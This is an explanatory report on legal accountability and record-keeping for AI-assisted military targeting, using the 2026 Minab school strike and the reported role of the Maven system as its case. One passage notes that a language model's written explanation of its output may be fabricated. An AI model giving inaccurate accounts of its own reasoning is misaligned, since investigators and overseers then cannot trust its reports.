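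There is a gap in individual criminal responsibility, but AI did not create it. Software may widen it by spreading one choice over more people and companies. The gap is much narrower for state responsibility, though victims may find it hard to hold a state responsible because they can rarely sue a foreign government over a military operation.

US law also gives suppliers some protection. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), the Supreme Court shielded military contractors from certain lawsuits over design faults if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the product met them and the contractor disclosed the dangers it knew about. It is unclear how this test applies to a language model, whose behaviour nobody can specify precisely. A government that wants its supplier to answer for stale data or a changed model should write that into the contract.

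### Records that can reconstruct a choice

Nobody can apply this division without knowing what the tool and the people did. An investigator would need at least seven records for each decision:

- **Inputs:** every report the tool used, with its source and the time somebody last observed its subject.
- **Versions:** the exact model, settings, instructions, map data and rules in use at that moment.
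- **Options shown:** the list as it appeared on the screen, including its order, scores and warnings.
- **Options discarded:** the rejected plans and the limit or score that removed each one.
- **Edits:** what people changed in the goal, the limits or the chosen plan, and who did so.
- **Timings:** when the alert arrived, the options appeared, someone opened each one and the order went out.
- **Reasons:** why the operator chose or refused, in a few words, and which outside checks the operator made.

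The Senate draft's requirement to record "target selection data and logic" would cover inputs and part of the ranking, but it does not clearly cover edits, timings or reasons, which are the best evidence of whether a person exercised any judgement.

Storage limits do not justify keeping a less complete record. A tool that produces 6,000 solutions an hour, at about 330 words each, generates roughly 12 megabytes of text an hour, or under 300 megabytes a day. Images take far more space, but the record can reference a protected copy instead of including them.

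An investigator can reproduce a fuel calculation or an ordinary mathematical search by running the tool again with the same inputs. This is unreliable for a language model, which may give a different answer the second time, so the original output must be kept. The model's written explanation cannot replace that output, because it may be fabricated.

The reasons for a decision are the hardest records to collect. A manager with three minutes cannot type a paragraph, and officers who expect an inquiry may write to protect themselves. Recording the radio and one spoken sentence of explanation would be quicker and probably more honest. An adversary who obtained the records would learn a good deal about how a force makes decisions, so they need strong protection. Someone outside the unit should hold a copy that the unit cannot alter.

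### The Minab school strike

The strike on the Shajarah Tayyebeh school in Minab, Iran, on 28 February 2026 shows how important such records are. Hindustan Times reports that two Tomahawk missiles hit the school and that some Pentagon staff knew within hours that the United States was responsible. The Pentagon began an inquiry in March but has not published the report, so most of what outsiders know about the findings comes from officials who described them to Bloomberg.

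A role for AI has been reported but not publicly established. The claims vary in strength:

| Claim | Public basis |
|---|---|
| The main targeting database still listed the site as military | Officials described this finding to Bloomberg; the inquiry's report is unpublished |
| Staff relied too heavily on the Maven Smart System to flag old or inconsistent intelligence | The same officials; Palantir, its supplier, says there is no evidence that its software was at fault |
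| Maven proposed the school as a target or ranked it highly | Not shown; The Washington Post reported only that Maven generated and prioritised targets in the campaign as a whole |
| Software chose the school without a human decision | No evidence |

The known error was therefore in a record that people had failed to update. The reported problem with AI was that staff expected it to catch old data, which could still be serious because people who believe this have less reason to check for themselves. But the public evidence does not show that the school would have been safe without Maven, and the Belgrade bombing shows that planners can make this kind of mistake without AI.

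Other reported causes concern people's working conditions. The order for an overwhelming assault at the start of the war left less time to finalise targets, and the department had cut staff who worked on protecting civilians.

The main dispute over the duty of precautions is about what was feasible. Satellite images showed walls between the school and the military area, separate entrances, a playground and sports markings, according to The New Indian Express. Some of the changes were almost a decade old, so a planner who looked at recent images would have had strong reason to doubt the label. The Pentagon could answer that the legal test is based on the information reasonably available to people at the time, and that the analyst's 2019 warning was in an unconnected system. This defence is stronger for the officer who approved the target than for the organisation that kept the systems apart.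 Time pressure is also a weaker excuse when the attacker chose the timetable.

Hindustan Times reports that a UN-backed fact-finding mission found "reasonable grounds to believe" that the United States committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks, at Minab and in a second strike at Lamerd. This is a lower standard of proof than a criminal court requires, and the finding is not binding. It concerns the attacks and does not establish what the software did.

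The seven kinds of record would answer most of the open questions about AI. They would show whether the school was on a list that Maven produced, what the screen displayed about the entry's age, whether anyone opened the images and how long approval took. Maven's part may have been small if the target came from an older list that planners drew up by hand, but if Maven ranked it highly and displayed no date, the developer and the testers would have much more to explain.

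The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* cites people familiar with the matter, who said in October that the inquiry had been almost complete for months but that officials planned to withhold the report until after the elections at the earliest. A Pentagon official replied that the investigation was still going on. The House bill would require the department to give the report to the House Armed Services Committee within 30 days of its completion, and the Senate draft also seeks its release. The House deadline is weak because the 30 days do not begin until the Pentagon declares the investigation complete.
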